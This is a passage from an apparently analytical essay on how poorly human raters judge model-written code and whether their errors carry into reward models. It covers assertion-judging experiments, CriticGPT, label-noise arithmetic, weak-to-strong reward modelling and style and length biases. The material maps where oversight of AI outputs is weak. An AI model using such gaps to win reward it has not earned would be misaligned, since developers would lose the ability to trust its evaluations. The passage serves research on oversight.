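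*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result has a stated property and raises an error if it does not. The researchers paired each of 26 HumanEval functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The programmers saw a working function with one of its assertions and judged whether the assertion described the function accurately.

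They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but also 51% of the incorrect ones. Kaufman and Murali report detailed results for five functions:

| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |

The incorrect assertion for `common` mishandles repeated values, like the program shown earlier. Nine in ten programmers wrongly accepted it, so two chosen at random would agree on it about 82% of the time. They would agree on the incorrect assertion for `choose_num` only 52% of the time. A researcher who measured difficulty by disagreement would conclude that `choose_num` was much harder, even though only 40% of programmers got it wrong.

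On `match_parens`, the programmers mostly rejected both assertions, including the correct one. These are extreme cases. Kaufman and Murali picked the first three functions in the table because they had the largest gaps in accuracy between their two assertions, and the average assertion had only about 14 judges. The cases still show that judges can almost unanimously accept an incorrect assertion or reject a correct one.

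The time programmers took was no better as a guide. Wrongly accepting an incorrect assertion, the mistake that matters most, was among their quickest judgments. It took 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 for correctly rejecting one.

People can also spend different amounts of time on the same code depending on how it is labelled. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a language model. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled passages, although their eye movements suggested that they read them no more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Park and others, in which readers spent less time fixating on code with less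 nesting, but correctness made no difference to total review time. Time may be a better measure of how hard code is to read than of how likely a reader is to misjudge it.

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers' stated confidence hardly varied with whether the assertion was correct or whether they were right. It averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5 in all these cases. Some assertions came with a written explanation that left out part of what the assertion required. Programmers who saw these incomplete explanations were more confident than those who saw none (4.25 compared with 3.99), but they were right only 54% of the time, compared with 63% without one.

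The same problem appears when people write code with a model's help. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Perry and colleagues found that developers who used one of OpenAI's code models wrote less secure programs on four of five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure.

### Contest programs judged without running them

The most direct test of the premise comes from OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training language models to help people find errors in model-written code. Most of the work used ordinary programming requests, but one experiment, reported in an appendix, used contest problems with test suites that could supply gold labels.

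Researchers sampled many solutions to challenging problems from a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4, then paired solutions that passed the tests with solutions that failed. Contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data had 20 minutes to decide which solution in a pair was correct, and they could not run the code. For some pairs, they also saw a language model's critiques of both solutions.

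The researchers plotted the contractors' accuracy against problem difficulty and found a strong downward trend. The contractors had to judge contest programs by reading alone, and they picked the failing program more often when the problem was harder. A hard problem can in principle have an easily checked answer, but this result is good evidence that some responses are harder to evaluate than others, as the premise requires.

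The critiques did not help significantly. The plot shows a small improvement, but McAleese and colleagues describe the results as broadly negative. They suspect an imbalance in computing power, because finding a correct solution to a hard problem took many attempts, while each solution received a single critique. They also used an early critic, without the search method they later developed. They expect that more capable critics could help in the same set-up.

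The researchers had to sample many solutions to assemble pairs that contractors struggled to tell apart within a reasonable time. Because they selected the pairs this way, the experiment shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are in the data that developers use to train reward models.

Faults in the tests could also explain part of the downward trend, though McAleese and colleagues do not discuss this. Suppose one in 1,000 sampled solutions to a hard problem is correct, and the tests wrongly pass one in 1,000 of the faulty ones. About half of the solutions that pass are then faulty. A contractor who is right 90% of the time when one program is correct and the other faulty, but can only guess when both are faulty, would score about 70%. On an easy problem, where half the samples are correct, false passes would be too rare to matter. Measured accuracy would therefore fall as problems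 became harder, even if the contractors' judgement did not change.

### How often reviewers miss faults

In their main experiments, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors much better conditions. Reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, consult reference manuals, and decline tasks. The median review took about 50 minutes to write. Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, so the researchers knew what there was to find.

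Language models still caught substantially more of these bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' results mainly to short reviews with few comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and lastly to bugs that were hard to spot. If they are right about the order, much of the error came from how the reviewers worked rather than from limits on what they could have understood.

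The inserted bugs were deliberately difficult. Contractors had to check that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. McAleese and colleagues also used a set of natural bugs that human raters had already found in ChatGPT's answers. Reviewers did better on those, but that set leaves out bugs that nobody had noticed. So neither set shows how often raters miss a typical natural bug.

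CriticGPT, the critic that the researchers trained, was more useful on ordinary code than on contest problems. On the natural bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. They preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person alone in 60% of comparisons. But CriticGPT reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Reviewers who worked with it could delete its false claims, so the teams made fewer false claims than the model alone, but more than unaided people.

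The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the response using the critique, and in 24% of cases concluded that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" responses. Two people may therefore agree because they have overlooked the same fault. But the 24% comes from responses that the critic had picked out, which probably contained more faults, and without gold labels the researchers could not tell whether the critiques had persuaded some contractors of faults that did not exist.

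Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on more ordinary comparisons. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair of Python programs, and the majority decided the verdict. Depending on the pair, the question was which program was correct, faster or more secure. Tests, a count of processor instructions and a security analyser supplied the gold labels. A verdict that the two programs were equal earned half a point. Their scoring rule makes it possible to separate the ties from the mistakes:

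| Question | Chose the better program | Called it a tie | Chose the worse program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is correct? | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Which is faster? | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Which is more secure? | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

The developers rarely chose the faulty program when judging correctness. Wen and colleagues' students did much worse, misjudging single programs 31.3% of the time, but a majority of three is usually more reliable than one person. Style may also have affected the developers' choices, because the correct programs were human-written reference solutions and the faulty ones were written by language models.

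In nearly three-quarters of the pairs, the developers saw no difference in security between the two programs, even though the analyser had found a vulnerability in one of them. None of the developers reported low confidence on any question, and they were more often very confident about security than about speed, although they scored lower on security.

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, too, people were worse at rejecting incorrect assertions than at accepting correct ones. The researchers propose that people may be inclined to accept a model's suggestions, and that it may take more mental effort to show that a logical statement is false than to confirm that it is true. The incorrect assertions were slightly more complex by one standard measure, but this did not explain the gap in accuracy.

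Ten more programmers reasoned aloud as they judged assertions. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an input on which it would fail (18 of 29 cases). In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. Programmers may therefore miss a faulty assertion that raises no suspicion, because they never try the input that would expose it.

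Annotators for *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark in which models write code to reproduce published research, also tended to accept the code they reviewed. In nearly every case where they disagreed with a model judge, the annotators had marked the code as correct. This is weaker evidence of annotator error, because the judge compared code with a reference solution and could wrongly reject a correct program that took a different approach.

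### What experience, time and running the code change

General programming experience seems to help less than one might expect. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy, though with 86 participants and about eight usable judgements from each, they could have missed a modest effect. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier studies in which both novices and experts struggled to detect errors in model-written code. Experience also does not seem to remove the influence of presentation. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers model-written JavaScript solutions with or without comments. The comments affected how much of the code the programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise.

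Specific knowledge may matter more than years of practice. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers missed bugs partly because they did not know the libraries involved, and Liu and colleagues suggest that judging security may require a specialist. These findings are the closest the experiments come to the case of an unfamiliar method, but none of the experiments compared raters who knew a method with raters who did not. They therefore do not show whether people reject correct programs because the method is unfamiliar, and there is much stronger evidence that people overlook faults.

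The effect of time is also uncertain, because none of these studies gave otherwise similar raters different time limits. Liu and colleagues' developers averaged 6.8 minutes on correctness questions and about 9 minutes on speed or security questions, which they answered less accurately. They probably took longer because those questions were harder. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers took a median of 50 minutes and still missed many of the inserted bugs.

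Running the code can help a great deal, depending on the inputs. Developers in Liu and colleagues' study said they could check correctness by testing a program by hand, which partly explains why they felt more confident about judging correctness. *BigCodeArena* (2025) reports that two experts who ran programs before comparing them agreed on 83.2% of their choices, though this measures agreement, not accuracy.

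*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a system that shows people a proposed test and asks whether a correct program should pass it. Participants who answered such questions were significantly more likely to judge the code correctly than those without the system. Of three participants the study describes, one ran none of the suggested programs, and the other two wrote their own tests, but none exposed the bug.

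In everyday work, people may test even less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed scientists about how they had checked model-written code on a particular occasion. Of the respondents, 52.8% described running it, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. These habits varied little with programming experience.

Running a program probably helps a rater more with correct code that looks strange than with faulty code that looks normal. A rater who distrusts the leap-year function can try 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, get four right answers and become fairly confident in it. But the same rater could run the faulty `common` program on a hundred pairs of lists and see only right answers, as long as no value appeared twice in the first list.

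## Whether rater error passes into the reward model

Raters misjudge some responses far more often than others. To reach their conclusion about the reward model, Zhang and Shen must also assume that it makes mistakes on the same responses as the people whose judgements trained it. This seems plausible because a reward model learns what counts as good from those judgements, but training combines many judgements, and the combination can be more or less accurate than the raters.

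### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose program A is correct, program B is faulty, and a rater who compares them chooses B with probability e. Training looks for the score difference d = r(A) − r(B) that gives the lowest average loss:

average loss = −(1 − e) × ln σ(d) − e × ln σ(−d)

The first term comes from the raters who chose A and the second from those who chose B. Raising d reduces the first term and increases the second. The two effects balance when σ(d) = 1 − e, and solving for d gives

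d = ln((1 − e) / e)

| Raters who choose the faulty program | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 |
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 45% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.41 |
| 90% | −2.20 |

Random error therefore shrinks the correct program's lead, but the ranking changes only when systematic error misleads more than half the raters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on training reward models with graded preferences, cites a similar theoretical result by Im and Li, who found that moderate error rates need not prevent effective learning if the data are well structured.

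Developers compared pairs of Python programs for Liu, Nguyen and colleagues. Based on their scores in this task, a reward model that treated all pairs of one kind alike would learn reward differences of 1.73 for correctness, 1.09 for speed and 0.39 for security. It would rank the better program first in all three cases, but a vulnerability would lower a program's reward by less than a quarter as much as a failed test.

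Raters can also judge responses one at a time, as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment did. A reward model trained on such judgments can fit each score to ln(share who accept / share who reject). For the function `common`, the correct assertion would score 0.25 higher than the incorrect one, even though nine in ten programmers wrongly accepted the incorrect one. For `has_close_elements`, the correct assertion would score 0.31 lower, because more programmers accepted the incorrect one. So few programmers judged each assertion that one or two votes could change either result.

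This calculation weakens the claim if the claim is about accuracy. The reward model could rank two kinds of response perfectly even if raters found one much harder to evaluate than the other. The raters' errors would only narrow the gap between scores, so the policy would gain less from getting the hard cases right.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the data contain enough comparisons of each kind for raters' errors to average out. A pair may receive only one judgement, so the errors have to average out across similar pairs. If raters err 30% of the time and the training data contain only three comparisons of some kind, there is a 22% chance that most of those labels favour the worse response. With 11 comparisons the chance is 8%, and with 101 it is close to zero.

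Novel solutions are rare by definition, so the training data may contain few comparisons that include similar ones. Random error, which does little harm on common responses, could then teach the reward model a wrong ranking. The accuracy reading could therefore hold for novel solutions even if raters judged them as accurately as familiar ones. But random error would make some novel solutions score too high and others too low, so it doesn't support the undervaluation reading.

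The formula also applies only if the reward model can distinguish different kinds of pairs. Suppose 90% of the pairs in a dataset are easy, with 10% rater error, and the other 10% are hard, with 80% rater error. A reward model that can distinguish them learns a reward difference (better response minus worse) of 2.2 for the easy pairs and −1.4 for the hard ones, so it scores the worse response higher in the hard pairs, as most raters did.

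A reward model that cannot distinguish easy pairs from hard ones learns a single reward difference from all the labels. Raters choose the better response in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of all comparisons, so the difference is 1.6 for every pair. This reward model ranks the hard pairs correctly, although four in five raters got them wrong. If 90% of the pairs were hard, raters would choose the better response only 27% of the time, and the reward model would rank the easy pairs wrongly too.

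*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors in preference data depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns. A reward model that memorises labels reproduces each mistake, so the errors don't average out.

A reward model may also learn a shortcut, a surface feature that usually accompanies quality. Suppose the correct response is longer in 80% of the training pairs. A reward model that scored length alone would rank 80% of similar pairs correctly and the rest incorrectly, even if the raters made no mistakes. Wrong labels probably make shortcuts more likely, because length is easy to learn from noisy examples, while learning to spot a misplaced index may take many clean ones.

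### Reward models trained on reversed labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on 160,800 pairs of assistant responses. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. Wu trained two reward models on each version of the data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Each model then ranked the responses in 8,552 held-out pairs whose labels Wu had not changed.

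Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% reversed, and fell to chance at 50%. The average score difference between preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner. It had halved for the smaller model when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and for the larger model when 32.6% were wrong.

This is the pattern that the formula predicts, and the numbers allow a closer check. If a share p of raters prefer a response and someone then reverses a random share s of the labels, the new share is

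0.5 + (1 − 2s) × (p − 0.5)

The fitted difference halves when s reaches 19% for a pair on which 90% of raters agree, and 25%, the highest value possible, for a pair on which they are almost evenly split. The smaller model's 16.3% is consistent with a mixture of such pairs and clearer ones. The larger model's 32.6% is too high for any such mixture, possibly because the model had not fully fitted even the original labels after a single pass through the data, so its scores had less far to fall.

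Wu's accuracy figures measure agreement with the original human labels, which contain mistakes. In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from the same dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Some of that disagreement must reflect differences in taste. Still, when people agree this weakly on a pair, the fitted difference between the two responses is only about 0.25, even before anyone reverses a label.

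The results also suggest that the reward model used length as a shortcut. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

Wu's last training experiment is the most relevant to hard responses. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with either the largest or the smallest score differences, rather than on pairs chosen at random. Reversing the clear-cut pairs left the average score difference largely intact, while reversing the close ones nearly eliminated it. With the close pairs reversed, the smaller model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% with the clear-cut pairs reversed and about 20% with a random 30% reversed.

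If the reward model could tell close pairs from clear-cut ones, the damage from reversing the close pairs' labels would have stayed mostly within those pairs, whose scores differed little. Instead it spread, which suggests that consistent mistakes on hard comparisons can also distort the scores of easy ones. But Wu identified the close pairs by the reward model's scores, so they may not be the ones that people find hard. Reversing every label is also an extreme form of systematic error, since real raters are unlikely to be wrong on every close pair.

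### Falling agreement where raters disagree

Much of the other evidence concerns responses on which people disagree, perhaps only because their tastes differ. If raters split 60 to 40 over a pair, no reward model can agree with more than 60% of them. Agreement would therefore be lower on contested pairs even for a reward model that always ranked the better response first.

This ceiling affects a result from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). Touvron, Martin and colleagues asked raters to record how much better their chosen response was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Their reward models agreed with the raters most often when the difference was significant and only slightly more often than chance when it was negligible. The negligible category consists mainly of pairs of nearly equal quality, plus some where the choice is a matter of taste. Raters would often disagree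 with each other on these pairs too, and without gold labels the result cannot show whether the reward models or the raters were wrong.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured disagreement more thoroughly, using open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 25 ratings of each of 15 responses to each of 50 requests (18,750 ratings in all), plus 12,500 judgements of pairs of responses. They compared the average human ratings with the scores of six reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark.

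Reward model scores correlated substantially less with human ratings on responses that people rated about equally and on those that divided people most. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward models learn mainly from pairs with clear differences and high agreement. They are concerned that reward models give different scores to responses that people value equally on average. A model that copied the average rater would not make this error.

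These cases involve responses of nearly equal worth and matters of taste, and part of the drop in correlation would occur with any scorer. A correlation falls when the values vary less, even if the errors stay the same size. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate with average ratings at 0.5 over all responses. In a group whose average ratings vary half as widely, the correlation would be 0.28. Responses that divide people also tend to have middling averages, because high and low ratings cancel out, so the average ratings in that group may vary less too. That group was also small, with between 15 and 120 of the 750 responses.

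Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, studied how uncertain a reward model is about contested responses. Their reward model starts with random noise and refines it into a score. Each run can end at a different score, so 32 runs produce a spread of scores for one response. They compared these spreads with the human ratings in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated the same responses from 0 to 4.

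The reward model's scores formed separate clusters more often for responses on which human raters disagreed. This happened for 55.5% of responses when the helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart, and for 63.2% when they included both low and high values. Even when the ratings were within one point of each other, it happened for 37.6% of responses. The percentages were almost the same for ratings of correctness.

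If people really are divided, such uncertainty represents their preferences better than a confident score would. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that a reward model trained on graded preferences also made fewer strong predictions when preferences were subtle.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes, using tasks with checkable answers. The model picked the best of several responses to each problem, and they measured its performance again after discarding the 30% of choices with the highest uncertainty.

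| Task | All choices | Most certain 70% | Implied for the discarded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 50.8% | 57.0% | 36% |
| Short Python problems (MBPP+) | 69.4% | 70.4% | 67% |

The last column follows from the other two. The reward model's uncertain choices were much worse than its other choices in mathematics, but only slightly worse in programming. It evidently made many confident mistakes about code, as one would expect if it failed to detect the faults.

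The two results together do not show that reward models make more mistakes on responses that people find hard to evaluate. One result comes from opinions about assistant responses, and the other from mathematics, code and similar tasks. Wang and colleagues had no human verdicts for those tasks, so they did not measure how often people misjudged the responses that the reward model got wrong.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 automated judges against choices that developers had made between two suggestions from language models. The suggestions were automatic code completions, edits to existing code, or chat answers, with about 500 examples of each. Most of the judges were language models prompted to compare the suggestions, but two were reward models, PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) and GRM-Gemma-2B (2 billion). The table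 shows how often each matched the developer's choice. The last column compares the developer's choice with the majority verdict of other people, who judged 30 examples of each kind.

| Type of suggestion | PairRM | GRM-Gemma-2B | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 50.6% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Chat answer | 51.8% | 53.4% | 70.0% |
| Edit | 47.0% | 45.8% | 66.7% |

GRM-Gemma-2B did best on completions and worst on edits, as did the other people, which is consistent with rater error passing into the reward model. But the comparison covers only three kinds of suggestion, and with 30 examples of each, the human figures have standard errors of 7 to 9 points. PairRM was close to chance on all three kinds.

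The study measures preference, which depends mostly on taste and context. A developer may choose a completion because it follows the project's conventions. A person or reward model that can't see the whole project may choose the other completion without being wrong about the code.

### Difficulty that does not come from raters

A reward model can misjudge the same responses as human raters without having learned the error from the raters. This may happen with subtle bugs, and possibly with complex responses in general.

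Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this explanation in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They built DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a reward model that writes criteria and a critique before scoring a response from 1 to 10. They examined by hand ten randomly chosen mistakes from each test benchmark. They attributed the mistakes mainly to a lack of expert knowledge and to responses that were too complex or specialised for the model, including those for tasks that required counting or pattern matching.

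One of their examples is a JavaScript function that lists the numbers in a sequence. The problem description gives the first four as 1, 3, 2 and 8. Two programs differ by one term in a sum, and the faulty one returns 11 where it should return 8. On its first attempt, DeepSeek-GRM gave both programs 8 out of 10 and called the correct formula a mistake. On two further attempts, it scored the correct program higher.

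A rater who ran both programs with the input 3 would see at once which was wrong, so this pair is hard only for a judge that has to read the code. A mistake learned from raters would also probably recur across attempts, but this one disappeared.

On tasks with checkable answers, DeepSeek-GRM was more than 90% accurate when Liu, Wang and colleagues gave it the correct answer along with the responses. Its training labels were the same whether or not it received the answer, so the improvement suggests that many of its mistakes came from lacking the correct answer, and fewer from having learned the wrong criteria for a good response.

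The hand-read sample is weak evidence by itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not count how many complex responses the model judged correctly, so they could be just as common among its correct judgments. In a few cases, the person checking the mistakes disagreed with the benchmark's label, so some of the model's "mistakes" may have been correct.

### Reward models that outperform their raters

The pooled reward model in the earlier calculation ranked hard pairs correctly because it applied what it had learned from easy ones. Researchers have studied whether this happens in practice by replacing human raters with a small language model, whose error rate they can measure and control.

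Burns and colleagues introduced this method at OpenAI in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. A larger model, the student, then learned only from the teacher's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its accuracy served as the ceiling. The usual measure of success is the share of the gap that the student closes:

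gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap. A student that copied all of the teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on work he had done at OpenAI, Leike (2024) described the original results. On a range of language tasks, student models clearly outperformed the smaller teacher models that had labelled their training data. On reward modelling, the accuracy curves were "mostly flat", so a much larger student was only slightly more accurate than its teacher.

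If people are like small models in this respect, the result supports the second premise, because most of the teacher's errors passed to the student. Leike called this reasoning by analogy, since people and small models differ. He also thought people were not yet weak supervisors, because they could usually tell whether a response from ChatGPT or Claude was good. He said this in July 2024 about ordinary responses, not ones selected because people misjudge them.

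Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) returned to reward modelling with newer models and asked whether a student's gains carry over to other data. Their teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and trained on one dataset at a time. They then tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets of its type.

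The gains were often small and did not reliably carry over to other datasets. One student trained on labels for Anthropic's harmlessness data outperformed its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new pairs from that dataset and by 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. Le and colleagues conclude that good results on familiar data can hide a failure to learn anything more general.

In another case, a student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on the dataset it was trained on, but did slightly worse than its teacher on a different one. Recovering more than 100% means outperforming the ceiling, and a figure this large is possible only when the teacher and the ceiling are almost equally accurate. For example, a gain of 1.23 points would produce it if the gap were 0.08 points. The small teacher's labels were therefore almost as useful as the human ones, so the experiment is weak evidence of what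 happens when labels are much worse.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels overwrites general knowledge that the larger model already had. To test this, they added a penalty for changing the model's internal representations during training. In one case, the penalty raised the larger model's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It did not help with every combination of datasets, but the result suggests that a large model may start with a better ability to judge quality than it can learn from its labels.

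These reward-modelling experiments use human preferences as the correct labels. They can show a student model recovering those preferences from a small model's imperfect copy, but not a reward model correcting mistakes that people share, because the test labels would contain the same mistakes.

Easy-to-hard generalisation avoids this problem by training only on cases that people can judge reliably. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained reward models on the easier problems in a mathematics benchmark, then used these models to choose among a policy's solutions to harder problems. The reward models improved the choice of solutions even though they had not been trained on any labels for the harder problems. The benchmark's problems have known answers, so the improvement was in correctness and not just in agreement with raters.

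Liu, Wang and colleagues report a related effect across subjects. They trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B with and without preference data from mathematics problems and tested both versions on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. The mathematics data raised accuracy on the benchmark's difficult chat comparisons from 70.4% to 78.3%, but lowered it slightly on ordinary chat comparisons, from 96.1% to 94.1%. Training on problems with clear answers apparently helped the model make finer judgements elsewhere.

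These results are evidence against a simple version of the premise, that a reward model can be no better than its raters on hard responses. How far they apply to code depends on what the easy and hard cases have in common. A reward model might learn from simple programs that failing to handle repeated values is a fault, and then recognise that fault in a long program where most raters miss it. But if none of the programs in its training data used the `^` operator to find an unpaired number, it would learn little from the easy cases about whether that method works.

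## Whether reward models mark down unfamiliar solutions

A reward model that has never learned how the `^` operator can find an unpaired number may well misjudge a program that uses it, but the score could be too high rather than too low. The undervaluation interpretation therefore needs a third premise, that errors on unfamiliar solutions tend to make scores too low.

The evidence on whether reward models penalize unfamiliar solutions is hard to interpret because a solution can be unfamiliar in several ways. Researchers have varied response length, the comments in a program and the predictability of the wording. Readers can easily mistake a result about any of these for a result about novel methods.

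### Method, style and predictability

A program's method is how it solves the problem, and a solution is novel when its method is rare among solutions to the same problem. Style covers names, comments, layout and the surrounding explanation, which a programmer can change without changing the method. Predictability is how well a language model can predict each token from the text before it.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measure predictability with a surprise score. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the score is

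average surprise = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | everything before it)

where T is the number of tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The first tokens of any text are hard to guess without context, which makes short texts look unusual. When the researchers scored stories alone, one that consisted of the word "Silence" had an average surprise of 6.2. They corrected this by having the model read the writing prompt first.

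Method, style and predictability can vary independently. Each of these three programs correctly adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first counts pairs:

```python
from math import comb

def total(n):
    # There are 1 + 2 + ... + n ways to pick 2 of n + 1 items.
    return comb(n + 1, 2)
```

If n + 1 people arrive one at a time and each shakes hands with everyone already there, the number of handshakes is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + n. Every pair shakes hands once, so counting the pairs gives the sum. The second program uses an ordinary loop but has a comment on every line:

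```python
def total(n):
    # Start the result at 0.
    result = 0
    # Go through each i from 1 to n.
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        # Add i to the result.
        result += i
    # Return the result.
    return result
```

The third uses the textbook formula and includes an example of its output, as Python programmers often do:

```python
def total(n):
    """Return 1 + 2 + ... + n.

    >>> total(7316)
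    26765586
    """
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

| Program | Method | Style | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts pairs | Rare | Ordinary | Mostly predictable once the comment has introduced the idea |
| Comments on every line | Common | Unusual | Predictable, because each comment gives away the next line |
| Formula with an example | Common | Ordinary | Less predictable, because the digits in the example are arbitrary |

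A reward model could mark down any one of these features and not the other two. For instance, a low score for the second program would not show how the model scores rare methods.

### Wrong code in a more elaborate style

The best-known test of style is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for trained reward models. Its code section began with 984 prompts from HumanEvalPack, an expanded version of HumanEval. GPT-4o wrote several responses to each prompt, and the researchers ran unit tests on them. They kept one response that passed and one that failed for each prompt, and dropped prompts without both, which left 228 pairs.

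GPT-4o then rewrote every response in two plainer styles. One version removed the Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists), and the other also condensed the content. This gave each problem three correct and three faulty responses, which make nine comparisons between a correct response and a faulty one. In three of these, both responses have the same style. In three "easy" comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in three "hard" ones, the faulty response does. The "hard" label is based on style, not on how often people misjudge the pair.

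Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy on the whole benchmark. On code, it did much worse when the faulty response looked better:

| Comparison | Chose the correct code |
|---|---|
| Correct response more elaborate (easy) | 75.9% |
| Same style | 56.9% |
| Faulty response more elaborate (hard) | 30.7% |

The easy comparisons suggest that the 30.7% reflects a strong preference for elaborate responses rather than a preference for wrong code. Skywork chose the more elaborate response 75.9% of the time when it was correct and 69.3% of the time when it was faulty, so correctness changed the rate by less than 7 percentage points. When style was held equal, Skywork did only slightly better than guessing.

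The other models had similar trouble. Among the 36 models with results for code, Nemotron-340B-Reward was the most accurate on same-style pairs, at 60.5%. A preference for elaborate responses was common in 2024, but four of the 36 did better when the correct response was the plainer one.

The differences in style between the code responses were also fairly small. Correct code responses averaged 503 tokens in the condensed version and 664 in the most elaborate one, whereas correct chat responses grew from 40 tokens to 423. The same preference may explain why Zhang and Shen's reward model gave the dense but correct fraction program a low score, since its rival opened with a longer explanation.

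Two features of the benchmark limit what its hard comparisons can show about training. Liu, Yao and colleagues describe testing the original responses, before GPT-4o rewrote them. If the rewriting broke some correct programs, reward models would have lost points for rejecting faulty code. They also note that language models tend to write code responses in a consistent style, so they used same-style accuracy for code when they compared reward models' results with the performance of policies trained on them. When a policy's responses look alike, a reward model has less opportunity to choose between them by style.

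Newer reward models do not all prefer longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including a later Skywork model that led a standard leaderboard at the time. They used school mathematics questions, each with one incorrect answer and two correct ones. The shorter correct answer averaged 171 words, the incorrect one 184 and the longer correct one 477. A reward model with no length bias should choose the shorter correct answer over the incorrect one as often as it chooses the longer correct answer over the incorrect one.

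All five models showed a length bias, but its direction varied. The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones marked them down and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for length. Since the direction of a style bias can evidently change with the training data, a 2024 result does not reliably predict which style a 2026 model will mark down.

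The same researchers found a more consistent bias against expressions of doubt. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. If a policy presents unusual solutions more tentatively than standard ones, the unusual ones could receive lower rewards because of their tone.

### Equivalent programs with different names and comments

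Changing a program's names or comments is a more precise test, because the code still does the same thing. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made such changes in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* and measured how they affected the judgments of six general language models prompted to decide whether a program was correct. These models had not been trained as reward models.

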